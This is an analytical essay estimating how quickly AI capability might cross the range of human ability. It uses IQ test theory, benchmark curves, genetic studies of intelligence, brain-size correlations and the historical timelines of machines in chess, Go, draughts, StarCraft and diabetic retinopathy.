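P = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and k is how sharply the question separates people of different ability. The chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% as ability increases by 4.4/k. On IQ tests this increase ranges from about 25 points to 70 or more, and 50 is typical.

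AI benchmark scores follow a similar curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute. They typically rise from below 10% to above 90% over half an OOM to two OOMs, with an average of about one. Equating the width of this curve with the width of the human curve makes one OOM worth about 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs. The argument's author gives a range of 25 to 100 points, or 1.7 to 6.7 SDs.

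One commenter thought the shape of the benchmark curves might be an artefact of how benchmarks are made. Benchmark makers choose questions that current models mostly fail and try to keep a test from being solved too soon, so they partly decide how wide the curve is. The author answered that a logarithmic scale is the natural one because the curves are symmetrical and similar in width only on that scale. This is a fair reason to use logarithms, but it doesn't justify the number 50.

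That number is only right if the human and machine figures are comparable. The human figure is for single questions, while the machine figure is for whole benchmarks, whose questions differ in difficulty. Models should need a smaller increase in compute to go from mostly wrong to mostly right on a single question than on a benchmark, and correcting for this would raise the rate. The rate could also be too high. Two people with the same IQ may have had very different educations, which makes the human curve less steep, whereas models of the same size learn from similar data. A machine might therefore go from 10% to 90% on a question with a much smaller gain in ability than 50 points.

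The author says an experiment could settle this by giving many models the questions from an IQ test and measuring how performance on each question changes with compute. The models may have seen published questions in training, so the experiment would need new ones. The author knew of nobody who had done it properly.

The nearest thing to a direct measurement is TrackingAI, a project by Maxim Lott that gives models IQ questions kept off the internet. The best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew by about one order of magnitude a year, that is only 1 to 1.3 standard deviations per order of magnitude. The author treats this as a lower limit, because a model with uneven abilities takes longer to raise its score on a whole test. That is plausible, but this measurement agrees with Greenblatt's rate,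 and the higher rate is supported only by an indirect comparison of curves.

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that machines will soon be vastly more intelligent than people. At 50 points per order of magnitude, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 orders of magnitude, which the author expects to run into physical limits.

### How many OOMs the human range would take

A span of six SDs, from three below the average to three above, covers about 99.7% of people on a normal curve. Dividing it by each rate gives the effective compute needed to cross it:

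| Basis of the rate | SDs per OOM | OOMs for six SDs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redwood Research, exams alone | 0.8–1.2 | 5–7.5 |
| Redwood Research, overall guess | 1.2 | 5 |
| AI Futures Project, implied by median case | 1.35 | 4.4 |
| Whole IQ tests, 2024–2026 | 1–1.3 | 4.5–6 |
| Davidson and Houlden, implied by a fourfold gain | about 2.3 | 2.6 |
| One training run of AlphaGo Zero | 2–4 | 1.5–3 |
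| Test theory, 50 IQ points | 3.3 | 1.8 |

The row for Davidson and Houlden assumes that the 6.25-fold difference between median and top researchers spans three standard deviations. A fourfold gain then covers about three quarters of that difference.

The rows use different populations, which accounts for part of the spread in the last column. Six SDs among professional researchers covers a different range of ability from six SDs among everyone who takes an IQ test. Still, the lower rates come mainly from language models' results on tests designed for people, and the higher ones from Go, test theory and productivity. Crossing six SDs would take about 100,000 times the effective compute (five OOMs) at the rate from exams, but about 60 times at the rate from test theory.

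### Past the best human

All these forecasts extrapolate a rate from inside the human range to outside it. Greenblatt guesses that, without genetic engineering, human ability in a profession reaches at most around seven to nine SDs above the median. His system is at about 11 after six OOMs. He therefore uses the SD as a proxy for the underlying quantity that makes people differ, and supposes that more compute can keep raising that quantity. This may be true, since maize breeders have pushed a trait far past its original range. But nobody has an independent way to check a claim that an AI is at 11 SDs. The claim amounts to saying that the system has had six more OOMs of progress, multiplied by 1.2.

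The value of each additional SD could also change above the human range. Redwood Research notes that the best researchers at an AI company seem far more effective than the median ones, so returns to ability are still large at the top of that range and probably don't collapse immediately above it. Greenblatt nevertheless thinks diminishing returns could set in only slightly further up. Davidson considered whether returns might instead increase, because the first mind to surpass every human would find many ideas that had been out of everyone's reach, including easy ones that nobody had taken yet. He suggested looking for this effect among people by checking whether the gap between the very best researcher and the tenth best is surprisingly large.

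The rate of gain per OOM is even more doubtful, because language models have learned mostly from what people wrote. They can learn from existing examples of good work up to the level of the best human. To go further, developers have to produce better examples than any person has written, and the test-theory argument implies that they would need over three times as much data with each OOM. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check many answers, so a model can improve by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero had the same advantage, since the rules of Go determine who wins. Answers in urban planning and geology can't be checked so quickly, so a rate measured on exams could hold for mathematical proofs but not for work in those fields.

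If human differences fail as a unit of AI progress, Greenblatt suggests extrapolating a quantity that has its own units. One candidate is how much algorithmic progress a researcher gets from a given amount of computation. Forecasters could measure this for median researchers, the best researchers and AIs. An AI that needed half as much computation as the best researcher to make the same advance would be twice as good by this measure, whether or not a human population of any size could produce someone to match it.

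## What causes differences in human ability

Even if differences in human ability can serve as a unit for measuring AI progress, they can't show how hard it is to build a better mind unless forecasters know what causes them. These causes are the first point on which the two sides disagree. One side thinks a genius's mind has slightly better settings, while Grace suspects it has fewer faults. Geneticists now have far more data on the question than they did when she wrote in 2015.

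### Common variants with tiny effects

Any two people's DNA differs in millions of places, and the versions that occur at each place are called variants. Geneticists look for the variants that matter for intelligence by comparing the test scores of people who carry each one with those of people who don't.

van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, ran the largest search so far for common variants, covering 490,700 people. Most of them belong to UK Biobank, a British health study that includes a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. About 38% had never taken the test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other variables. These estimates are rough. When the researchers hid some real scores and predicted them in the same way, the predictions correlated with the real scores at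 0.46. But the test is rough too, since one person's scores on two occasions correlate at only about 0.6.

Researchers have found 620 separate genetic variants associated with higher or lower scores. All common variants together account for about 16% of the variance, or about a fifth when only measured scores are counted. No single variant has a large effect. If 10,000 equally common variants with equal effects shared that 16%, each copy would change a person's IQ by less than a tenth of a point.

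Rarer variants add to the total. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 UK Biobank participants, including variants as rare as one copy in 10,000. Common and rare variants together accounted for 33% of the variance in scores on the same reasoning test. Comparisons between relatives gave an estimate of 41%, and the difference could be due to chance.

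Twin studies give a higher estimate of the heritability of general intelligence, 60% to 80%. The short test may explain much of the difference, because random error adds variance that isn't genetic. If only 60% of the variance in scores is stable from one occasion to the next, then 33% of the total variance is 55% of the stable part. For years, estimates from DNA had been lower than estimates from families. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both sides of the dispute over this gap agreed that the new study had settled it, but disagreed about how.

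### Rare variants that break genes

If Grace's explanation is right, rare harmful mutations should lower ability. Researchers can test this best in genes that code for proteins, because they can often tell from the DNA that a variant cuts the protein short.

van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which rare damaging variants affect reasoning scores, and in all 26 the variants lower them. Carrying one typically costs 0.25 to 1 SD, or about 4 to 15 IQ points. Fourteen of the genes already had established links to developmental disorders. Yet the results barely changed when the researchers left out people with a recorded diagnosis, which suggests that some ordinary adults score lower because of one damaged gene. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, looked at 76,783 adults without schizophrenia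 and also found lower general ability among carriers of damaging variants, in genes where broken copies are unusually scarce.

One gene, KDM5B, shows how much larger these effects are than those of common variants. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, studied about 455,000 UK Biobank participants and found a broken copy of KDM5B in roughly one in 1,900. Carriers had about a year and a half less schooling than other people, while a typical common variant associated with education changes schooling by 1.4 weeks per copy. The researchers also found that mice with one broken copy did worse than normal mice on a test of spatial memory, and mice with two did worse still, which differences in upbringing or income can't explain.

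Mutations that reduce survival and reproduction often affect thinking too. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko et al., 2026) reports that the more strongly selection has acted against broken copies of a gene, the more such a copy lowers reasoning scores in UK Biobank. Among 6,495 British children with IQ scores at ages 4, 8 and 16, some of them estimated, those with more of this genetic damage had lower IQs. Damaging variants inherited from parents explained about 3.5 times as much of the variance in IQ as new ones, as one would expect if harmful mutations accumulate over generations.

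Genetic variants with large effects add little to the overall variation in ability when few people carry them. A broken copy of the gene ANKRD12 lowers ability by about half an SD, but van den Berg and colleagues found only 154 carriers among 438,285 people, so it explains less than 0.01% of the variance. Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that all rare variants in protein-coding genes together explain 1% of the variance in adults. Among the children they studied, their measure of genetic damage explained 1.4% at age 4, and the association weakened as the children grew up.

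In early childhood, damaged genes also do more to explain low IQ scores than high ones. At age 4, the association between genetic damage and the IQ score that marks the lowest 5% of children was 3.9 times as strong as its association with the score that marks the highest 5%. By age 16, the difference was no longer detectable.

### Checks within families

A genetic variant can be correlated with high test scores without affecting the brain. Educated parents pass on their books, income and neighbourhood as well as their DNA, so any variant that is common among them will appear to raise scores. Comparing relatives removes much of this bias. Children inherit one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so genetic differences between siblings don't depend on the home they share.

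The associations usually shrink under this check. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) combined data on 178,086 siblings and found smaller effects within families than across the population, for both cognitive ability and education (*Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*). Malawsky and colleagues had DNA data, partly inferred, for the parents of 4,968 children. An index that adds up variants associated with education still predicted the children's IQs after the researchers adjusted for the parents' variants, but less strongly.

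*Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (2026) reports that, in Norwegian data, only one of 26 variants associated with educational achievement still passed the usual statistical threshold after adjustment for the parents' DNA. This is partly because family comparisons are less precise, with standard errors 37% larger here, so some real effects would also have missed the threshold. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* (2024) reports that estimates for social and behavioural traits shrink most in family comparisons, and suggests that the standard corrections for ancestry have been insufficient for some of these traits.

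The estimated contribution of common genetic variants may drop less within families for the reasoning test than for education. Using scores from the first test session, van den Berg and colleagues estimated this contribution at 23% across the population and 21% within families. But the within-family estimate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the true drop could be large.

Malawsky and colleagues detected no shrinkage for rare damage, but they could check only 958 children. The mouse experiments are further evidence that broken genes lower ability. So researchers have better evidence that any particular damaged gene is a cause than that any particular common variant is, although rare damage explains much less of the variance.

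### Schooling, practice and inherited culture

Malawsky and colleagues also compared genes with other influences on the children. Premature birth explained 0.35% of the variance in IQ at age 4, and the mother's illness during pregnancy explained 0.18%. Parents' education had a much stronger association with IQ, about as strong as the child's own index of education variants had after the family check. Parents' education is an ambiguous measure because educated parents may teach more at home, live in better areas and differ from other parents in many other ways.

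Practice can create very large differences in ability on a single task. Most people can repeat only four or five digits backwards, while people who train their memories can recall hundreds of digits. Schooling has also produced large differences between whole populations. The median person today can read and do written arithmetic, which the median person a thousand years ago couldn't. Average IQ scores also rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, which is known as the Flynn effect. Genes can't change that fast, so the cause must be environmental, such as schooling, nutrition or familiarity with tests.

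These changes are compatible with genes accounting for a large share of the variance, because that share describes differences within one population at one time. If all children attend school for about the same number of years, schooling will explain little of the difference in their scores, even if they would all score far lower without it.

The genetic share of differences in ability can include the effects of practice. In twin studies, this share rises from about 20% in infancy to about 60% in adulthood, and the children's index of genetic variants linked to education predicted IQ better at age 16 than at age 4. One possible reason is that older children choose more of what they do. A child whose genes make puzzles slightly more enjoyable may do thousands of them, and the resulting skill will count as genetic even though it came from practice.

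### How much of the spread is damage?

Damage accounts for some of the variation in human ability, but the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for most of it. The toy calculation assumes that harmful mutations alone would give IQ an SD of 10 points, but measured variance can replace this assumption. Rare damage to protein-coding genes explains 1% of the variance in IQ. Because SD is the square root of variance, this damage alone would produce an SD of only 1.5 points, a tenth of the actual 15.

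The full figure should be higher, because most rare variants are outside these genes. Wainschtein and colleagues studied 34 traits, and protein-coding DNA accounted for only about a fifth of what rare variants contributed. The table shows what all rare variants would do to IQ on two assumptions about their share of the 33% of variance that DNA explains on the reasoning test:

| Assumed share of the genetic contribution | Share of all variance | SD from this cause alone |
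| --- | --- | --- |
| 22%, the average for the 34 traits | 7% | 4 IQ points |
| 43%, the share for education | 14% | 6 IQ points |

These figures may overstate the damage, because some rare variants are harmless or even helpful. They also leave out variants rarer than one copy in 10,000. When Wainschtein and colleagues included those variants, their estimate of the total genetic contribution rose or fell by about 6% for the average trait.

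Common variants could be damage too. If a variant lowers IQ by a tenth of a point, its carriers have almost as many descendants as anyone else, so it can become common by chance. One version of each of the 620 variants is associated with lower scores, but the statistics can't show whether that version is slightly faulty or whether both versions work acceptably. If most of the lower-scoring versions are slightly faulty, damage explains much more of the spread than the evidence from rare variants suggests.

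The genetic evidence gives little support to the idea that people differ mainly because some have rare broken genes and others don't. Most of Grace's caution still holds, because her conclusion doesn't require that idea to be true. Schooling and practice also make people differ, no matter how hard it is to design a better brain.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

If common variants are settings, a brain with all of them right would be around 100 SDs above the average, according to the simpler of Hsu's two calculations.

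Suppose that intelligence depends on 10,000 places in the genome, that each has a better and a worse version, and that which one a person gets is like a separate coin toss. People would have 5,000 of the better versions on average, with an SD of √10,000/2, or 50. A person with all 10,000 would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 SDs. Nobody gets near this naturally because the chance of inheriting almost all the better versions is vanishingly small.

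More generally, with N places and a probability p of having the worse version at each, a person with none of the worse versions is √(Np/(1−p)) SDs above the average. With 10,000 places, the result depends heavily on how common the worse versions are:

| Probability of the worse version | Average number carried | SD | SDs from the average to none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 | 100 |
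| 10% | 1,000 | 30 | 33 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The two explanations of human differences therefore imply different limits on how much ability could improve. If the worse versions of genes are rare faults, most people already lack nearly all of them, and removing the rest would help less. An improvement of a hundred standard deviations is possible only if the average person has the worse version of about half of the genes involved.

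Hsu's calculation also treats genes as the only cause of differences. If genes account for a third of the variance in scores, a genetic difference of one SD changes scores by √0.33, or about 0.57, SD, and Hsu's figure of 100 SDs falls to 57. The realistic figure is lower still, because part of the measured effect of common variants comes from family background, which changing a child's DNA would not affect.

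The largest uncertainty is whether genetic effects would keep adding up beyond the range of living people, as they seem to within it. According to *A modeling of complex trait phenotypic variance determinants* (2024), biologists think that the heritable part of most traits comes almost entirely from effects that add together. Chen and colleagues tested this directly by checking whether a broken gene does more or less harm in people with many favourable common variants, and found no sign of either.

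But these observations cover a tiny part of the range. In the coin-tossing model, people from six SDs below average to six SDs above have between 4,700 and 5,300 of the better versions. All the evidence comes from between those two numbers, but the extrapolation continues to 10,000. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over such a short stretch, so we would expect a straight line among living people whether or not the curve flattens at higher numbers.

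Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* gives an intuitive version of this worry, comparing Hsu's claim to the idea that a nutritional supplement could make people so big and strong that they were five light years tall. Bodies have to stand up and pump blood, which limits their height, and brains presumably have limits too. Alexander translated 100 SDs as an IQ of about 1,000. At 15 points per SD it would be 1,600, but neither number means much so far outside the range of real people.

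Some variants also affect more than one trait. Besides lowering test scores, broken copies of KDM5B are associated with weaker muscles and lower bone density. About 8% of the variants that Wainschtein and colleagues linked to any of their 34 traits affected at least two. Choosing 10,000 variants only for their effect on test scores might therefore produce a person with serious health problems. The maize breeders in Hsu's example could avoid this kind of failure because each generation had to grow and reproduce before they selected the next, but nobody has tested a human genome with thousands of simultaneous changes.

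A much weaker version of Hsu's claim is still plausible. If the effects kept adding up for only a tenth of his 100 SDs, the result would be a person about ten SDs above average by his reckoning, or nearly six after allowing for the environment. That person would match or exceed the most able people who have ever lived, but Hsu's figure of 100 is no guide to how much more able a human could be.

### What each cause would tell an AI developer

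Differences caused by damage would provide almost no evidence about design, except possibly when the damage changes the amount of something. Having one working copy of the gene KDM5B seems to be worse than having two, and Chen and colleagues suggest looking for drugs that activate the gene's protein and might improve thinking. Nobody has shown that an extra dose raises ability above normal, but if it did, this fault would have pointed to an improvement.

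If differences in human ability come from many small settings, that would give more support to the view that AI will cross the human range quickly. Each improvement would need no new machinery, and the gains would roughly add up, so a developer with a system at the level of a weak human could hope to improve it by adjusting its existing parts. Researchers need samples of hundreds of thousands of people to find the human settings because they can't rerun a childhood with one genetic variant changed. AI developers can retrain a small model with one setting changed. But they already tune their systems this way, so they may have made many of the easy improvements before a model reaches the human range.

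If clever people differed from others mainly in having more brain tissue or spending more energy on thinking, developers could expect to take AI across the range of human ability mainly by building larger models or letting them compute for longer. The genetic studies can't establish whether people differ this way, because a variant that raises test scores might enlarge the brain, improve its wiring or make a child more patient. Brain volume is a more direct measure of how much tissue a person has.

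If differences in ability come from practice, that would suggest AI can improve by training on more data. A chess master and a beginner can have equally good brains, and a machine could go from beginner to master by training for longer, with no change in design. This applies well to games, because a program can play millions of them against itself. It applies less well to general knowledge, because language models have already read far more than any person and would gain little from the extra reading that separates a well-read person from a poorly read one.

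Differences in ability that come from inherited culture are weak evidence about brains. A modern pupil can solve equations that the best ancient mathematicians could not, because other people worked out the methods in between. A forecaster can infer that ability depends heavily on what there is to learn from, and a model trained on human writing receives much of that inheritance at once.

The actual mix of causes supports the case for fast AI progress slightly more than Grace's objection alone would suggest. Common variants explain far more of the measured variance than broken genes do, and at least some of them probably adjust how the brain works rather than damage it. But family background inflates their apparent effects, and practice may account for some of the rest.

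Even a complete explanation of human differences would apply to AI only by analogy. A genetic variant changes how a human brain grows but leaves the rest of its design in place. Geneticists can show that such a small change raises a person's score, but not that a corresponding small change exists for an AI built differently. To argue that one does, a forecaster needs evidence of how much AI systems have improved when developers changed their size, data or settings.

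## What brain size suggests about returns to scale

If people with bigger brains think better because their brains are bigger, AI developers can copy the difference by building a larger model. No other known cause of human differences translates so directly to AI. Scientists have measured the relationship between brain size and ability many times, so a forecaster can work out how much ability a tenfold increase in size should bring and compare that with how much machines have improved.

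### How closely brain size and intelligence go together

The first study to measure brains with MRI scans, in 1991, covered 40 students and reported a correlation of 0.51 between volume and intelligence. Larger studies have found a weaker relationship. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 independent samples with over 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ. Because researchers can reasonably disagree about which studies to include and how to combine them, the team also compared 432 defensible ways of doing the analysis. Most gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, with a full range of 0.10 to 0.37.

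Part of the decline probably arose because studies that found stronger correlations were more likely to be published. In an earlier meta-analysis, the average correlation was 0.30 in published studies and 0.17 in unpublished ones. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided this problem by registering their analysis plan in advance. Among 13,608 UK Biobank participants, they found a correlation of 0.19 after controlling for age, sex, height and ancestry. The reasoning test had only 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and random error in its scores lowers the measured correlation. Correcting for that error raises the correlation to as much as 0.25.

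Family background could still produce a correlation like this, so Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, checked whether it holds within families. The within-family correlation was 0.18 for brain volume in a sample of 1,022 people and 0.19 for head circumference in another of 2,698, both corrected for measurement error. Earlier studies, with fewer than 100 people each, had not found that the sibling with the larger brain tends to score higher.

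Lee and Morris (2025) review the genetic evidence and conclude that the relationship between brain size and intelligence is "probably causal". If brain size affects intelligence, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ, though other variants could raise IQ without enlarging the brain. An early comparison fitted this prediction well. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to larger brains were also associated with higher IQ, while only 62% of the 243 variants linked to higher IQ were associated with larger brains. But the first pattern has weakened as bigger studies have added more variants. Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a stand-in for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions.

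### How much brains differ in size

One standard deviation of brain volume is about 12% of the average. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. Ratios are the right measure for a comparison with compute. The largest human brain in the sample is only 1.4 times the smallest, a range of about 0.15 orders of magnitude, while the smallest is at least twice the size of a chimpanzee's. Alexander noticed that the gap between the largest and smallest human brains was about as wide as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's, which is roughly true of the absolute differences in volume but not of the ratios.

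*Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022) treats the narrow spread in human brain size as a puzzle. Language models improve roughly with the logarithm of their size, and no ordinary person has twice as many neurons as another. Differences in brain size should therefore have very little effect on intelligence, yet people's intelligence varies a great deal.

Most of the difference in ability between people doesn't come from brain size, which resolves most of the puzzle. In the study by Nave and colleagues, an extra 100 cubic centimetres was associated with 0.14 SDs on the reasoning test. At that rate, the 450 cubic centimetres between the largest and smallest of the 46 brains would predict a gap of about nine IQ points, a small part of the human range. Nine points is still a lot for so small an increase in size, since Greenblatt's overall estimate for AI, 1.2 SDs per OOM, would predict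 only about three points.

### From brain volume to a rate per OOM

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research turns the brain evidence into a rate of its own:

1. One SD of brain volume is about 12%. Multiplying 1.12 by itself 20 times gives nearly ten, so a brain ten times the average size would be about 20 SDs above average in volume.
2. Each SD of volume goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. Twenty of them would bring 20 × 0.3, or 6 SDs.
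3. If training compute is proportional to brain volume, one OOM of compute is therefore worth about 6 SDs of IQ.

This is five times Greenblatt's overall estimate. At this rate, a machine would go from three SDs below the human average to three above with ten times the effective compute, which would take about ten months at recent growth rates.

A weak correlation can produce such a high rate because one SD of brain size is 12%, which is only a twentieth of an OOM. The calculation therefore multiplies the small gain per SD by 20. It also assumes that the increases compound. If each SD instead added 12% of the average brain size, a tenfold brain would be 75 SDs above average in size and the rate would be over 22 SDs per OOM. We can't tell from real brains which assumption is right, because the two give nearly the same results over the range in which people differ.

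Greenblatt's 0.3 is higher than most of the recent estimates. The sibling studies suggest about 0.2, which lowers the rate to 4 SDs per OOM.

The step from brain volume to training compute is also debatable. The compute needed to train a model depends on its size multiplied by the amount of data, and developers get the best results by increasing both together. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about 3.2 times as large and give it about 3.2 times as much data. Greenblatt therefore considers treating a tenfold brain as the equivalent of a model with ten times the size and ten times the data, which would need a hundred times the compute. Each OOM of compute then pays for only half an OOM of size, and the rate falls by half:

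| Correlation between volume and IQ | SDs per OOM, compute proportional to volume | SDs per OOM, model size up half an OOM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.37 (highest in the meta-analysis) | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.30 (Greenblatt) | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.24 (main result of the meta-analysis) | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.20 (roughly the sibling studies) | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 (lowest in the meta-analysis) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Another adjustment concerns synapses, the connections between neurons. A neuron in a larger brain has more neighbours to connect to, so a brain that is 12% larger might have more than 12% more synapses. Greenblatt mentions as possible evidence that chimpanzees seem to have fewer synapses per neuron than humans in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. If the number of synapses grows with the square of volume, each SD of volume represents about 25% more compute, and the rate falls from 6 to 3 SDs per OOM.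 For a halfway case with 19% more synapses, Greenblatt gives a rate of 5, although the same arithmetic gives about 4.

A bigger brain also does more computation per thought. A brain ten times larger would do ten times as much, whereas a model trained with ten times the compute needs only about three times as much compute to run. Some of a large brain's advantage may come from this extra computation. Greenblatt therefore prefers an estimate of 4 to 5 SDs for a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

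### Why the rate may be too high

The calculation treats the whole correlation as the effect of size. But a harmful mutation could make a brain both smaller and less effective for its size. Building a larger AI model would reproduce only the difference in size. Comparing siblings doesn't solve this, because siblings inherit different mutations.

The genetic evidence limits how much shared damage could matter. Suppose rare mutations explain 7% of the variance in both IQ and brain volume. For IQ, that is the lower of the two figures derived earlier from whole-genome data. Even if the same mutations harmed both traits in the same proportions, they would produce a correlation of only √(0.07 × 0.07), or 0.07. Subtracting that from the correlation of 0.24 leaves 0.17, which lowers the rate in the middle column from about 5 SDs per OOM to 3.5. Shared damage could matter more if many common variants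 are also slightly harmful.

Ageing could also explain the correlation, since it shrinks the brain and lowers test scores in other ways too. Nave and colleagues compared people of the same age, but some people age faster than others. Still, the correlation was only slightly lower among participants aged 62 and over than in the younger groups, and Pietschnig and colleagues found it in children as well as adults. Ageing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the correlation.

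The difference between men and women is better evidence that ability doesn't depend on brain volume alone. In Nave and colleagues' sample, the correlation between sex and brain volume was 0.62, which implies that men's brains were larger by about 1.2 SDs on average. But according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, average intelligence differs very little between the sexes, or not at all, probably because other features of the brain, such as women's thicker cortex, compensate for size. If each SD of volume always added 0.2 to 0.3 SDs of IQ, men would score four to six points higher on average. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a given increase in volume always brings the same gain, because a difference in size can have almost no effect on ability when other things differ too.

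The biggest extrapolation in the calculation is from 12% to tenfold. The 46 brains cover less than a sixth of an order of magnitude, so the rate extends the trend more than six times as far as the data go. Nave and colleagues also found that the relationship seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with the smallest and largest brains. Such people are rare, and illness may explain some of these cases, but the finding is a reason to doubt an extrapolation to a brain ten times the normal size.

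Chimpanzees offer a rough check in the other direction. Their brains are about half an order of magnitude smaller than a human's, so at Greenblatt's rate of 6 SDs for each tenfold increase in volume, an average chimpanzee should be about 3 SDs below the human average, with an IQ of around 55. People with that score can usually hold a conversation, which chimpanzees can't do. Most of the gap between the species may come from changes other than size, which would make brain size a poor guide to differences between minds. Otherwise, size must bring much larger gains over large differences in volume than it does among people, which would mean that Greenblatt's rate is too low.

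Comparisons between other animals haven't settled how much neurons contribute by themselves. For AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence*, 83 people read descriptions of how four unnamed animals behave in the wild. One bird and one primate had similar numbers of neurons, and the other bird and primate had twice as many. Readers judged the two animals with more neurons to be more intelligent overall, mainly because they used tools. This fits the idea that extra neurons help even in brains with different designs, but four species are too few to show how much.

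### Why the rate may be too low

A person with a larger brain doesn't get a longer childhood or more schooling, so the extra neurons have to learn from about the same amount of experience as everyone else's. A developer, however, can give a larger model more data. The human correlation could therefore understate what an AI would gain from a balanced increase in size and data. If so, the estimates in the right-hand column of the table are too pessimistic, because they count extra data as an input even though people with large brains never received it.

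Brain volume may also be a poor measure of what makes people more intelligent. If intelligence depends on the number of neurons in a few critical regions, which total volume tracks only loosely, it will correlate less with volume than with that number. Adding neurons in those regions could then raise intelligence more than adding volume would. To get a similar gain, an AI developer would have to know which parts of a model correspond to those regions.

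### Why machines have gained less per OOM

Language models have gained about 1 SD per OOM on exams, while Greenblatt's first calculation gives 6. Much of that difference disappears with less generous assumptions. Using the sibling correlation and letting model size rise by half an OOM for each OOM of compute gives about 2 SDs. Removing some of the damage that affects both brain size and ability would bring the figure closer to the 1 SD seen in language models. At 2 SDs per OOM, a machine would need about three OOMs to cross a range of six SDs, which would take two and a half years at recent growth rates instead of about four.

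If a real difference remains, human brains may make better use of extra size than today's models do. Evolution had a very long time to find a design that works well at the size of a human brain, while AI developers have had only a few decades.

Greenblatt gives the brain comparison less weight than the recent trend in machine learning because he expects AI systems that do AI research to roughly continue that trend, at least at first. He expects progress to move closer to the returns seen in human brains later, at least once systems are well beyond human ability.

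## How long machines have taken to cross the human range

Exams, brain sizes and test theory are indirect ways of estimating how long machines will take to get from the level of a weak human to that of the best. On some tasks machines have already crossed that range, so forecasters can look up how long it took. The older crossings mostly took decades. Language models have crossed large parts of the range in about two years, but developers have also been increasing spending and computation very quickly.

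### Four games and an eye disease

Chess has the best records. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the first complete chess program appeared in 1957 and played at an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level. Machines passed the best human about 49 years later, in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove it would have had a higher rating. The start date is less certain than the end date, because the 800 rating comes from a diagram in a 1999 book that seems to give no source for it.

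Machines took more than 30 years to cross the human range in Go. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) found that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, but could not establish when they first surpassed them. She dates the end of the crossing to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player and a newer version then beat that version in 89 of 100 games.

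AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) estimates that machines took about 38 years to cross the human range in English draughts, or checkers. The period starts in 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, though there is little direct evidence of how well it played. It ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook never beat him, so it had roughly matched the best human but had not clearly passed him.

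StarCraft, a real-time war game, took about 20 years. Korzekwa (2020) had the impression, from talking to people who write StarCraft programs, that a program could beat a new player as soon as the game came out in 1998. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional who had apparently finished 13th in that year's world championship circuit. The end point is therefore below the best human, and it comes from the sequel, StarCraft II, while the start comes from the original game.

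The medical case is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images of the retina. Johnson (2018), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compares algorithms with eye doctors, who on average caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first algorithm, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases and cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes. Google's 2016 algorithm caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson describes the time between the two algorithms as around ten years, but they are twenty years apart. The first algorithm was already close to the experts, so the comparison doesn't include a beginner stage.

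| Task | Start | End | Years in the human range | Years from first attempt to beginner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | about 0 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | under 19 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 | about 4 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | 20 | about 0 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, near expert level | 2016 | 20 | not applicable |

The last column counts against Yudkowsky's chart, which suggests that machines should spend most of their development reaching the level of a weak human and very little getting from there to the best. In these games they did the reverse. But the first attempt at a chess program isn't comparable to the mouse on the chart, because its programmers gave it the rules, a way of searching through possible moves and the rough value of each piece. It could therefore begin at the level of a person who had just learned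 the game.

Image recognition followed the pattern the chart suggests. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), machines took over 14 years to sort photographs into categories as well as an untrained person, and then only three more, from 2012 to 2015, to outperform a trained one.

### Who counts as a beginner, and who as the best

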